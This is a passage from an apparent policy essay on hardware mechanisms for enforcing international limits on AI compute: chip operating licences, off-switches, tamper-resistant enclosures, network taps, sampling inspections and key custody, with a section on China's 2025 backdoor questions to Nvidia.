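In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie describes a cycle that repeats for as long as the chip is in use:

1. A circuit on the chip generates a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever issues licences.
2. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce and sends it back.
3. The circuit checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to a stored number, the usage allowance.
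4. Every operation that the circuit controls reduces the allowance by one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work until a new licence arrives.

The chip generates the nonce so that the host cannot replay an old licence, whereas in attestation the verifier chooses it so that the host cannot replay an old report. Petrie uses 128-bit nonces. He estimates that even after 36 trillion licences, roughly what a million chips might use in five years, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 10⁻²⁵.

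Petrie chose an arrangement in which nobody has to send the chip an order to stop, because such an order cannot reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. By contrast, Forzani's Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), describes a switch that disables or slows the chip when an outside monitor sends it a 64-byte trigger. That could suit a company that wants to halt its own AI system in an emergency, but a host state could defeat it by blocking the trigger at the firewall.

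Because the circuit counts operations, it doesn't need the date, and the host gains nothing by tampering with a clock. The drawback is that an idle chip keeps its allowance. If the inspectorate sent a week's allowance every week and the host used only half, the host would build up a reserve. In Petrie's design the allowance resets to zero when a chip loses power, but a host could leave the chips on. The issuer therefore has to account for what the chips have used before signing more.

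Licences can also reach a data centre that has no outside connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that hardware can check a licence offline and that someone can deliver renewals by hand. Petrie estimates that each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces (random numbers), which comes to a gigabyte for the whole data centre and fits on a memory stick. He accepts that operators may worry about what else leaves the building with the nonces, since stolen data is easy to hide among random numbers.

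### A lock in firmware

Petrie's earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, puts the whole mechanism in firmware. A chip needs three features to support it:

- a check that the manufacturer signed the firmware
- rollback protection
- memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot easily rewrite

Petrie concluded from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 probably had all three. He estimated that a manufacturer could produce a proof of concept in about three months and a sturdier version in six, and could then send it to chips already sold.

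A licence in this design is a small file that identifies one chip and contains a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an H100. The chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than any the chip has used before, so it has to store the last number in memory that the host cannot reset.

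Petrie suggests using spare fuses of the kind that hold the rollback counter, but thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of them. If a chip has 100 spare fuses, uses one per licence and has to last five years, each licence must cover about 18 days. At the working rate assumed earlier, the data centre could perform 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. The chip could instead request a new licence each time it starts, including random data in the request. This needs no spare fuses but makes the system more complicated.

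The owner can also save these licences for later, because they are not tied to a particular nonce. A host that had secretly saved ten week-long licences for each chip could perform 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations after it blocked the check-ins. Petrie proposes that regulators ask for an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

He also acknowledges that, without hardware changes, the system is vulnerable to physical attack, but argues that such attacks might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A treaty would face a further weakness, because the firmware file contains the public key that the chip uses to check licences, and anyone who can sign firmware can substitute their own key. A host that controls the chip's designer could therefore remove the licence restriction from every chip with one update.

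### Thousands of locks on each chip

The embedded design of September 2025 moves the check into the chip's circuits and repeats it in thousands of small security blocks. Each block generates its own nonces, checks its own licences and controls a simple but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. If the block stops, that operation stops too, and the chip's results are wrong. The public key is part of the permanent circuitry, so a firmware update cannot change it. In the main version, the block holds no secret for an attacker to read.

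An attacker usually needs only one way in. Petrie wants attackers to have to get past thousands of blocks without damaging the chip. Suppose, for illustration, that the host's engineers can disable a block without harming neighbouring circuits 999 times out of 1,000. They would then have a 37% chance of safely disabling every block on a chip with 1,000 blocks, but only about one chance in 22,000 on a chip with 10,000.

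That calculation is probably too favourable to the design. Manufacturers already sell chips with some faulty cores switched off, so the host might be able to work around a few dead blocks. The calculation also assumes that the host would have to unlock each block separately. A mistake in the shared circuit design or a stolen licence key would unlock all of them at once.

To guard against shared flaws, Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on the same chip, some using different cryptography and some using none. In his example without cryptography, the block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce selects 50 of them. After about 100 licences (his allowance for five years of monthly licences plus some extras), the host might have seen half of the secret. It would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in the next answer. Guessing the rest would take roughly 2²⁵ attempts, or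 about a year if the block waits a second between attempts.

It is hard to say how well all this would hold against a host state. The main adversary in Petrie's threat model is a non-state project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise, which wants to secretly unlock at least 10,000 chips. He calls a state that openly attacks chips in its possession the "ambitious" case. Such a state might have helped to design or manufacture the chips, and might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. The chips in the imagined data centre are worth $3 billion, so their owner could reasonably spend more than $1 billion on unlocking them.

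The embedded off-switch is also a paper design. Petrie lists attacks and countermeasures, but he does not report building a chip with these blocks or asking anyone to try to break one.

### Work on the idea in 2026

Some development has continued. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, cite a code repository from this year by Petrie and Peter Drotos called "Security Block Architecture". But Ansari put off-switches in his "requires R&D" category in April. He also criticised the embedded design for leaving its blocks exposed across the surface of the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. (An alternative design with one protected security processor is easier to enclose, but then everything depends on that processor.)

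In September 2026, Axios still described the operating licence in CNAS's 2024 report as a proposal (*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). Axios also reported that the software company Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch", but that product blocks the credentials an AI agent needs and does not affect the chip. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose using lapsing licences as part of a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). They concede that mechanisms requiring new hardware are not ready to deploy.

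Chips already in use are harder to restrict. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), current hardware has no such licensing, and manufacturers cannot add it to chips that lack certain firmware. Many existing chips would therefore stay outside the system for the rest of their useful lives. Petrie's firmware design could work on some of them, but only if their owners installed it. A government with 100,000 unrestricted chips would have to agree to restrict them before any dispute began.

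Ma and Forzani object to the off-switch because shutting down a whole chip disrupts harmless work as well as dangerous work, and because they regard the switch as a single point of failure. They would instead use four controls that each slow part of the chip's memory system by a chosen amount. In simulations of Nvidia's A100, an older accelerator, one control alone reduced performance by up to 80%. The simulations covered calculations used to run language models, not to train them. Ma and Forzani also assume that a human attacker may have the chip in hand but cannot alter its circuits, although a host would try to alter them in an open takeover.

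### How much work the chips can do before they stop

After a host state withdraws its cooperation, licensed chips can keep running until they use up their remaining allowance, which can be a lot of computation across 100,000 chips.

operations left = number of chips × operations per second × seconds of allowance

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, this gives:

| Full-speed allowance left | Operations the data centre can still perform | Compared with the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ |
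|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.4% |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 times |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 10 times |

A week's allowance is close to the research group Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and a week's allowance would cover only about 5% of such a run. A weekly licence might therefore be short enough for a treaty that aims to stop a new frontier model, but far too long for one that caps training at 10²⁵ operations.

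The host can choose when to withdraw, and will presumably do so just after a renewal. If the inspectorate sends renewals early to avoid interrupting honest users, the chips may briefly hold almost two licences' worth of authorised use. The host can also use this remaining time to continue training a model it has already partly trained.

The same formula gives the longest allowance that keeps the host below a cap. For a cap of 10²⁵ operations, it is 2.9 days with 100,000 chips and about seven hours with a million. The limit depends on how many chips the host can use on one model, so splitting them among ten buildings does not necessarily make a longer allowance safe.

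Very short licences can shut down honest hosts. If licences last a day and the inspectorate's own server fails for two, every data centre that depends on it stops. Petrie suggests making licences last for days and preparing emergency routes, such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. For the imagined data centre, a two-day allowance can just about accommodate repairs while limiting misuse. It gives engineers 48 hours to repair a cable, but a host that faked the fault could perform 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations in that time.

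Some proposals would slow the chips instead of stopping them. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which an accelerator drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. At that speed the data centre would take 289 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, which leaves ample time for diplomacy. The strongest of Ma and Forzani's four controls slowed training by only 80% on its own. With that slowdown, the data centre would reach the same total in about two weeks.

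An effective stop also gives the government more to lose by refusing to cooperate. In the earlier examples, it could block the check-ins and carry on using its chips for everything else. With a licence, it would lose its weather forecasts and commercial AI services along with the prohibited run. The inspectorate can make each renewal conditional on the reports that are due, so that a host has to keep supplying evidence to keep its chips running.

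### Agreements whose rules stay in the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of agreement that states could build on secure chips. In a verification-based agreement, the chips help each state prove that it is following the rules, but do not enforce them. A state can stop proving this whenever it likes, and the others can respond by abandoning the rules too. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the rules. For example, they could block any training run above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. The chips would accept new rules only if all the participating states, or a large share of them, had signed them.

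If the government in the running example left a ruleset-based agreement, its 100,000 chips would keep blocking prohibited runs, whereas leaving a verification-based agreement would immediately free them from all restrictions. A ruleset also improves on a simple operating licence because the host could use its last week of allowance only for permitted work, rather than for anything it liked.

Writing such rules is much harder than counting operations. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip would need a program that could determine, from technical information alone, whether an arbitrary calculation was dangerous, but the danger often depends on what somebody later does with the result. They suggest building a few clear prohibitions into the chips and leaving the rest to verification.

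A limit on connections is one rule that doesn't depend on what the chip is computing. The chip would exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips, which would make it difficult to combine thousands of them for a large training run. But Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, so this rule may be becoming less effective.

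A state that can manufacture chips could still leave a ruleset-based agreement gradually, by making new chips without the rules. Aarne and Petrie regard the delay as an advantage, because it gives other states time to react. They point out that no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. A host that imports all its accelerators would take even longer to leave, unless it could defeat the rules on the chips it already had.

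Aarne and Petrie are more worried that one state might secretly break the lock. Suppose it finds a software flaw that frees all its chips at once, while its rivals' chips remain bound by the rules. If every state has to approve changes, it can refuse to sign any update that would release or repair its rivals' chips. It would then be the only state free to train whatever it wanted. They think even the possibility of this could lead important states to reject a ruleset.

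They use a simple model of two rival states to compare the agreements. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Winning an unrestricted race is worth W, while losing it is worth nothing. The race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability D, and if it does not, the state that left first wins with probability P. Leaving first is worthwhile if

W × (1 − D) × P > 1

With the example values W = 1.5 and D = 0.1, a state should leave only if P is above 0.74. Under a verification-based agreement, the other side soon notices the departure and joins the race, so P stays fairly close to 0.5. If P is 0.6, leaving is worth 0.81, compared with 1 for staying, so the state does better to stay. If a state has secretly broken the rules in its own chips while its rival remains bound, P might be 0.85, which makes leaving worth 1.15.

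Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification-based agreements would probably be more stable, except in a world where a few hours of unrestricted computing could bring a decisive advantage. In that world, rules built into the chips would be safer. The conclusion also depends on how likely it is that a state can break the lock secretly and at scale. If engineers have to open the chips one by one, as Petrie hopes, a state that leaves the agreement gains its advantage slowly, and its rivals may find out in time. If a downloaded program is enough to break the lock, then the lock is a danger, as it is in the model.

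### Who controls the licence keys

Whoever issues licences can also refuse them for reasons unrelated to the treaty. A rival government might withhold them during a trade dispute or just before a war. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also objects that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". An attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing key would permanently disable all the chips that depended on it, and one who stole the key could issue unlimited licences.

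Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups of the key in different countries, which makes it harder to destroy but gives a thief more places to steal it from. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If the 100,000 chips were divided equally among ten keys, a thief with one key could unlock only 10,000, but those could still perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Because the matching public key is part of the circuitry in the embedded design, the inspectorate could not replace it after a theft. The affected blocks would accept forged licences for as long as the chips worked.

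His main answer to both coercion and theft is to require signatures from several parties. How much this helps depends on how many signatures the chip needs. With five signatories, the possibilities include:

| Signatures the chip needs | Signatories who must refuse, or lose their keys, to stop it | Keys a thief must steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

If the chip needs all five signatures, a thief must steal five keys, but any one government can shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature. Requiring only one signature prevents a single government from doing this, but a thief then needs only one key. Requiring three of five is a reasonable compromise in theory, but Ansari rates control by several parties as "speculative" because nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

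The table also leaves out the case where the host is one of the five. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of a group of major states could be enough, so all of them would have to agree to disable a user's chips. That protects users against abuse, but a major state could then license its own chips forever, and the mechanism would restrain only states outside the group. If the chip needed three signatures, the host would need two other members to sign. If it needed all five, any member could stop another's chips by refusing to sign.

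Aarne and Petrie mention that some states might welcome such a veto, because a country falling behind in AI could use it to make the leading countries slow down or share their technology. They suggest that chips might always permit small calculations, or work the parties had once approved, to limit the harm from a refusal. A withheld licence would then stop a large training run without shutting down a hospital's software, though they expect such exceptions to be difficult to build into early versions.

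In a variant from RAND, the verifier would see the licences but could not withhold them. A host might accept this much more readily, since no foreign government could turn off its chips. While the host cooperated, the verifier would know how much computing the host had authorised. But if the host stopped cooperating and could issue valid licences without showing them to anyone, the chips would keep running and the verifier would see none of the licences. The chips could require a receipt from the verifier before accepting a licence, but then the verifier could stop them by withholding the receipt. An automatic receipt from a machine that neither side controlled would avoid this, if the two sides could agree on where to put the machine.

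## Can tamper-resistant hardware replace inspectors?

Device keys, usage meters and operating licences are useful to the inspectorate only while the host's engineers cannot reach the circuits that hold them. The inspectorate can guard against tampering by sending people to inspect the hardware or by asking for hardware that is harder to open. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often make up for immature technology. For example, inspectors who are allowed to read the code running on the chips need no new device to tell a training run from a weather forecast. Once the host has expelled the inspectors, the technology would have to compensate for the lost access.

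Interference with a tamper-evident device leaves marks that an inspector can find. A numbered seal across the lid of a server is a simple example, since anyone can cut it but not without leaving a trace. Interference with a tamper-proof device either fails or disables the device. (Engineers often call the disabling kind "tamper-responsive".)

Suppose the government expels the inspectors on 1 June and its engineers open the servers on 2 June. The seals break as designed, but no inspector is there to see them, so they are useful only if inspectors return. A tamper-proof chip would have to stop the engineers on 2 June without any help from inspectors.

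### Inspecting a sample

While inspectors still have access, they don't need to open 100,000 servers. If they examine a randomly chosen share p of the chips, and the host has altered k of them, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Each altered chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − p, so all k of them escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their study of hardware guarantees, apply the formula to new devices leaving the factory. If testers examine one device in a thousand and an attacker has slipped in 1,000 compromised ones, the testers have a 63% chance of picking at least one. (Their footnote labels the formula as the chance of picking none, but it gives the chance of picking at least one.)

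The same formula works for inspections in the field. In the imagined data centre, one chip in a thousand means a sample of 100.

| Altered chips | Time they need to reach 10²⁵ operations | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 790 years | 0.1% |
| 320 | About 2.5 years | 27% |
| 1,000 | 289 days | 63% |
| 3,200 | 90 days | 96% |
| 32,000 | 9 days | Over 99.99% |

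Sampling therefore works well against a large secret training run, which needs thousands of chips, but badly against theft of a finished model. Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device may be enough for such a theft.

The table assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. In *Part II* of the same study, Petrie and Aarne (2025) mention Cold War seals that attackers can apparently defeat. If inspectors recognise only one altered chip in ten, their chance of catching a host with 3,200 altered chips falls from 96% to 27%, and they would have to examine 1,000 chips to restore it. If the host used a software flaw that leaves no mark, a larger sample would not help.

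Cankaya points out that the number of checks needed to detect a given percentage of violations does not grow with the size of the system. This helps less with a treaty that caps training runs, because the cap is a fixed amount of computation. The 3,200 chips are 3.2% of a data centre with 100,000 chips but 0.32% of a national stock of a million. Inspectors would have to examine 1,000 of the million chips, rather than 100, for the same 96% chance of detection.

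When the host expels the inspectors, p is zero, so the formula gives zero for any number of altered chips, however good the seals are.

### A cheat who must stay hidden

Cankaya bases his design on the idea of a covert adversary, which he takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. It is deterred, on this account, when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

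The inspectorate needs only one check to succeed once to catch a host in this position. Suppose it has five independent checks, such as seals, cameras, electricity readings, network records and staff interviews, and each has a 30% chance of exposing a secret training run. Together they have an 83% chance of exposing it. The inspectorate can add more cheap, imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

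Cankaya accepts that the host could build a replica of the monitored site, test attacks there in secret and use only the reliable ones. But it would still have to defeat all the layers at once in the real data centre. To stay hidden, it would also have to make the monitor produce plausible false records, because a monitor that stopped working would reveal the attack.

After the host openly withdraws from the agreement, it can try to break into the chips as often as it likes. Suppose its engineers have a method that works once in 100 attempts and otherwise ruins the chip. During the agreement, the host would have to explain a growing number of ruined chips to the inspectors. Once it has expelled them, it can try the method on 300 chips, which gives it a 95% chance of at least one success. At $30,000 a chip, this costs $9 million, or 0.3% of the value of the chips in the data centre. The threat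 of exposure no longer deters the host either, because everyone already knows it has withdrawn.

If the engineers learn from one success how to open the other chips reliably, they can free most of the data centre's chips. If the success was luck and the method still works only once in 100 attempts, they will ruin 99,000 chips to free 1,000.

Cankaya assumes that even in the worst case, members want to hide their evasion, so his argument supports relying on imperfect hardware during an agreement but not after an open break. Petrie and Aarne make the same assumption for treaty verification, reasoning that nobody needs a device to reveal an open breach. That is true, but the other parties would still want to know whether the host had performed 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations since leaving.

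### Watching the cables

The network taps in Cankaya's design, described earlier, hash the traffic of AI servers without relying on the chips' reports or device keys. Cankaya thinks the field should largely give up trying to build advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. He notes that nuclear arms control researchers have worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

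His taps avoid the problem by letting each side check the other's equipment. A passive optical splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, copies the light in a cable. Both sides can inspect it under a microscope, and it contains no logic that anyone could have corrupted. Another splitter gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends to the inspectorate, so the host can recompute the hashes from its own records and confirm that no secrets are leaving with them. Cankaya wants the taps to use fixed circuits, with no software to attack, and to compare results from processors made by different suppliers.

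He aims to deploy the system within weeks or months and to keep its cost below 10%, ideally below 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, is investigating whether passive splitters work on the fastest links. Researchers have reprogrammed a network switch to scrub hidden messages from traffic, but Cankaya says nobody has yet built that function into fixed circuits, as a treaty would probably require. Training is harder to monitor than the everyday use of a finished model because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data with one another. The taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sample its very fast internal links.

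A tap records only the cable it is attached to, so a cheating host could lay another cable, or send data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya therefore calls physical security a prerequisite. He wants constant monitoring of the site's perimeter, the taps' cabling, and everyone who enters and what they touch. He also wants sensors for suspicious radio or acoustic signals, and random inspections of the important parts.

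A guarded tap could give better evidence than the chip's own report. Without guards, an electrician with no knowledge of chips could unplug the fibre from the tap and connect it straight to the network in minutes. The inspectorate would notice that the hashes had stopped, but the AI chips would keep running at full speed. An inspectorate that relies on taps instead of on-chip security therefore depends even more on the host letting its people stay.

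### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could keep enforcing rules after the guards had left. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) encloses each accelerator and its memory with a much simpler chip called a guarantee processor. This processor checks the data and instructions going in and out against agreed rules, signs statements about what it finds, and can block work that breaks the rules. Its design would be public, so that rival states could audit it without seeing the accelerator's trade secrets.

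For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne suggest placing the guarantee processor on the only route for data into or out of the enclosure. Engineers might do this by replacing the card that connects the accelerator to the network. The verifier would then not need to understand or trust the accelerator's internal workings.

They show how such processors could enforce a cap on a training run spread over many chips:

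1. Each accelerator starts with empty memory, and its guarantee processor gives it a new session number and a count of zero.
2. The guarantee processor counts the accelerator's operations and keeps a table of every other session whose work could have influenced its data.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another, the whole table goes with it.
4. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own table. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

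The table's entries add up to the amount of computation behind the result, whereas a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. The table gives the correct total, 3,000. Even for a million chips, the table would take up about 30 megabytes.

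A host could try to reset the count by taking a partly trained model out of the system and bringing it back as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the system accept large amounts of incoming data only with an auditor's approval or after a delay. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations and each restart took three months, a host would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷.

All of this depends on the enclosure. One design has a fine conductive mesh in its walls and a circuit that constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties. Drilling through the wall changes the reading, and the circuit then wipes the device key. A battery keeps the circuit working if the host cuts the power. Other sensors would monitor for lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage.

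Wiping the key stops an intruder from signing false reports in the chip's name, but the accelerator can still compute. To limit what a host can do after an open takeover, the enclosure also has to destroy the accelerator before anyone can cut out the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do this: a surge from charged capacitors, many one-way electrical switches spread across the chip, and nanothermite, which produces intense heat when ignited.

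Heat and breakdowns make it hard to wrap an AI chip this way. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to get through the wall without leaving a route for a probe. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. At that rate, the government's data centre would have about 54 interruptions a day. Any repair that required opening an enclosure would give the host an innocent reason to open it.

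Designers could put a whole rack of chips in one enclosure, with spares to replace those that fail. This would be quicker to develop than one enclosure per chip, but each successful break-in would free more chips. One of Nvidia's recent racks holds 72 accelerators, so a host that needed 3,200 would have to open 45 enclosures instead of 3,200. Inspectors would still have to check about 90 enclosures for a 95% chance of finding one that had been opened.

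### What exists and how long the rest might take

Some of the parts exist. Petrie and Aarne found four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the American FIPS-140 standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, though researchers did break an older IBM model. But the four devices protect small security processors, and engineers would have to adapt the enclosures to the shape and heat of an AI chip. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype had also monitored an accelerator's power use in fine detail. This is a step towards the guarantee processor, but it provides little evidence about the enclosure.

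The published estimates cover quite different products:

| Source and date | What it would take the time to do | Estimate | Finish if work began on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Harden existing on-chip features | 18 months to 4 years | Mid-2025 to early 2028 |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Design and test one version of flexHEG | Under 2 years | By November 2026 |
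| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Develop flexHEGs that can classify a chip's work | 2 to 5 years | Late 2026 to late 2029 |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | Make existing data centres tamper-evident | 1 to 3 years | 2026 to 2028 |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | Deploy flexHEG, if it is easy to fit | 2 to 4 years | 2027 to 2029 |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | Build flexHEG into new chips and displace the old ones | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Late 2028 to early 2033 |

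Most of these ranges run beyond 2026, so it is too early to call the estimates wrong. They also depend on someone doing the work. Petrie and Aarne had in mind a project costing $10 million to $100 million, with help from chip designers, and wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027 because many data centres were due to be built by 2030.

There is already reason to doubt the shorter development estimates for hardware that must resist tampering while unattended. In 2026 Cankaya judged that full protection against a highly capable adversary was unlikely in the near future, "if ever", and the record of commercial chips supports his judgement. Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evident enclosures would take only two to ten person-years to adapt from existing methods. Cankaya's judgement does not count against that estimate, and he too would use seals, as one layer among several at a guarded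 site.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the finished product. They think a verifier could trust well-made flexHEG chips without even knowing where they were. Aarne and Petrie, who helped design flexHEG, set out what it would take to do without a register of chips:

- Every device would have to be perfectly tamper-proof and disable itself beyond repair when attacked.
- The rules in the devices would have to block every violation.
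- Nobody could be worried about chips outside the system.

They consider this very unlikely when states first come to rely on flexHEG, and so they include random inspections in their plan.

### Could the hardware hold out for long enough?

Hardware that a state can eventually break might still be good enough. Petrie and Aarne argue that a flexHEG only has to make the drawbacks of breaking the rules outweigh the benefits. A host in a hurry needs thousands of working chips, and if most attempts to break into a chip destroy it, the host may run out of chips before it has enough working ones.

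Redundancy could make this more likely. Aarne and Petrie suggest several enclosures, one inside another, with rival blocs designing and making one each. Petrie and Aarne suggest three guarantee processors from different manufacturers that vote on each decision. A weakness that one manufacturer left by accident or on purpose would not then be enough to get in. (The embedded licence blocks described earlier use a similar idea within a single chip.)

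How well the enclosures must work depends on the treaty's cap. To reach 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, the host needs 3,200 of its 100,000 chips to survive, so the enclosures would have to defeat nearly 97% of its attempts. To reach 10²⁶, it needs 32,000, so the enclosures would have to defeat only a little over 68%. If the enclosures also made each chip take two technicians a week, rather than the day assumed earlier, a team of a hundred would need more than a year to finish enough chips for the 10²⁵ run, even if they never ruined one.

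Petrie and Aarne concede that nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but say the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost is the c in the earlier formula for the host's total cost, F + n × c, and the disagreement is largely about its size. They also expect a state that openly breaks a treaty to assign thousands of experts to the problem. If those experts found a flaw in the guarantee processor's software, they might unlock every chip without opening any enclosures.

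An attack exercise could supply some of the missing numbers. A well-funded team would get several hundred finished devices, the full design documents, a year or two to work and no need for secrecy. It would record how long it took to find a method, how many chips survived, how much work each chip took and whether software alone was enough. It would then try its best method on 100 fresh chips. If all 100 attempts failed, the sampling formula would give 95% confidence that the method works on no more than about 3% of chips, just below the 3.2% that the host needs for the smaller run. If half the chips survived, the host could expect to free about 50,000, and the enclosures would have failed for either cap.

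An enclosure failing a test would be more convincing than it passing, because another team might have a better way to break in. A state that found one would have good reason to keep it secret if its own chips were going into the enclosures. The most motivated honest testers would probably be engineers from the rival state, which would be relying on the enclosures to hold.

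## Why would a host state accept chips that report on it?

The harder the hardware is for a host's engineers to defeat, the more reason a cautious government has to keep it out of its data centres. If the engineers cannot remove a lock from the chips, the government has no defence against a foreign power that misuses the lock.

Suppose that the government in the running example has not yet bought its 100,000 chips. It can import chips that need an operating licence from abroad, or buy domestic ones that need no licence. Importing is the better choice if

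G > q × L

where G is what the imported chips are worth to the government beyond the domestic ones, q is the chance that someone abroad withholds the licences for reasons of their own, and L is what the government would then lose. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that $3 billion buys only 60% as much computing from domestic makers as from foreign ones. The imports are then worth $1.2 billion more. If losing all the chips at once would cost the country $6 billion, counting the disruption, the government should import only if q is below 20%.

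If the government's engineers could break the lock within a few weeks, a cut-off would cost only $1 billion, and the government could import the chips even if it was certain that the cut-off would come. But a lock that the host can break so quickly is of little use to the verifier. The government also tolerates less risk of a cut-off as domestic chips improve. Once they offer 90% as much computing for the money, the imports are worth only $300 million more, and with the unbreakable lock the government should refuse the imports unless q is below 5%.

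A feature that only sends reports is easier to accept because the host can block the messages, which makes L much smaller. The host may still worry that the reports reveal its chips' locations to a rival, or that the feature includes a hidden way to switch the chips off.

### China's questions to Nvidia

China raised both worries in 2025. On 31 July, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors (hidden ways in) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet American export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts who it said had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as already mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents but published no technical evidence.

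Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely. Five days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He accepted optional software that the user controls, such as find-my-phone features, but rejected controls built into the hardware. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The US government promoted this encryption chip in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages, and researchers soon found flaws in it.

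Even if Nvidia's denial was true, China had no easy way to check it, because the company does not publish its full chip designs. The denial, made in August, also could not bind Nvidia in later years, because the company is subject to American law and Congress was already considering a bill on the subject.

Chinese policy then turned further against foreign chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the same regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use only domestic AI chips.

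But after the United States agreed in December 2025 to license the H200, a much stronger chip, China let three of its largest technology companies buy it, according to a Reuters report that the Washington Examiner cites. Reuters described this as an attempt to balance China's need for AI chips against the growth of its own industry. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive said the first Chinese orders had started to appear, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*.

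Few of those chips seem to have arrived. The US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that none had shipped as of that month. Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. Beijing's reluctance may explain part of the delay, but so may politics in Washington, where senators were demanding that Commerce suspend the licences.

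It is hard to tell how much of China's resistance comes from fear of backdoors. A government that wants its companies to buy from Huawei benefits from warning them about Nvidia's security, whether or not it believes the warning. The January approvals suggest that China will take the risk when it needs the chips enough, as the inequality predicts. The approvals do not show that China would accept a compulsory reporting feature, because Nvidia was not offering the H200 with one.

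### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, the American bill that alarmed the regulator, has since moved closer to becoming law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 to advance it on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported on 15 July that senators planned to add the act to their version of the annual defence bill through the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the bill's leaders put together.

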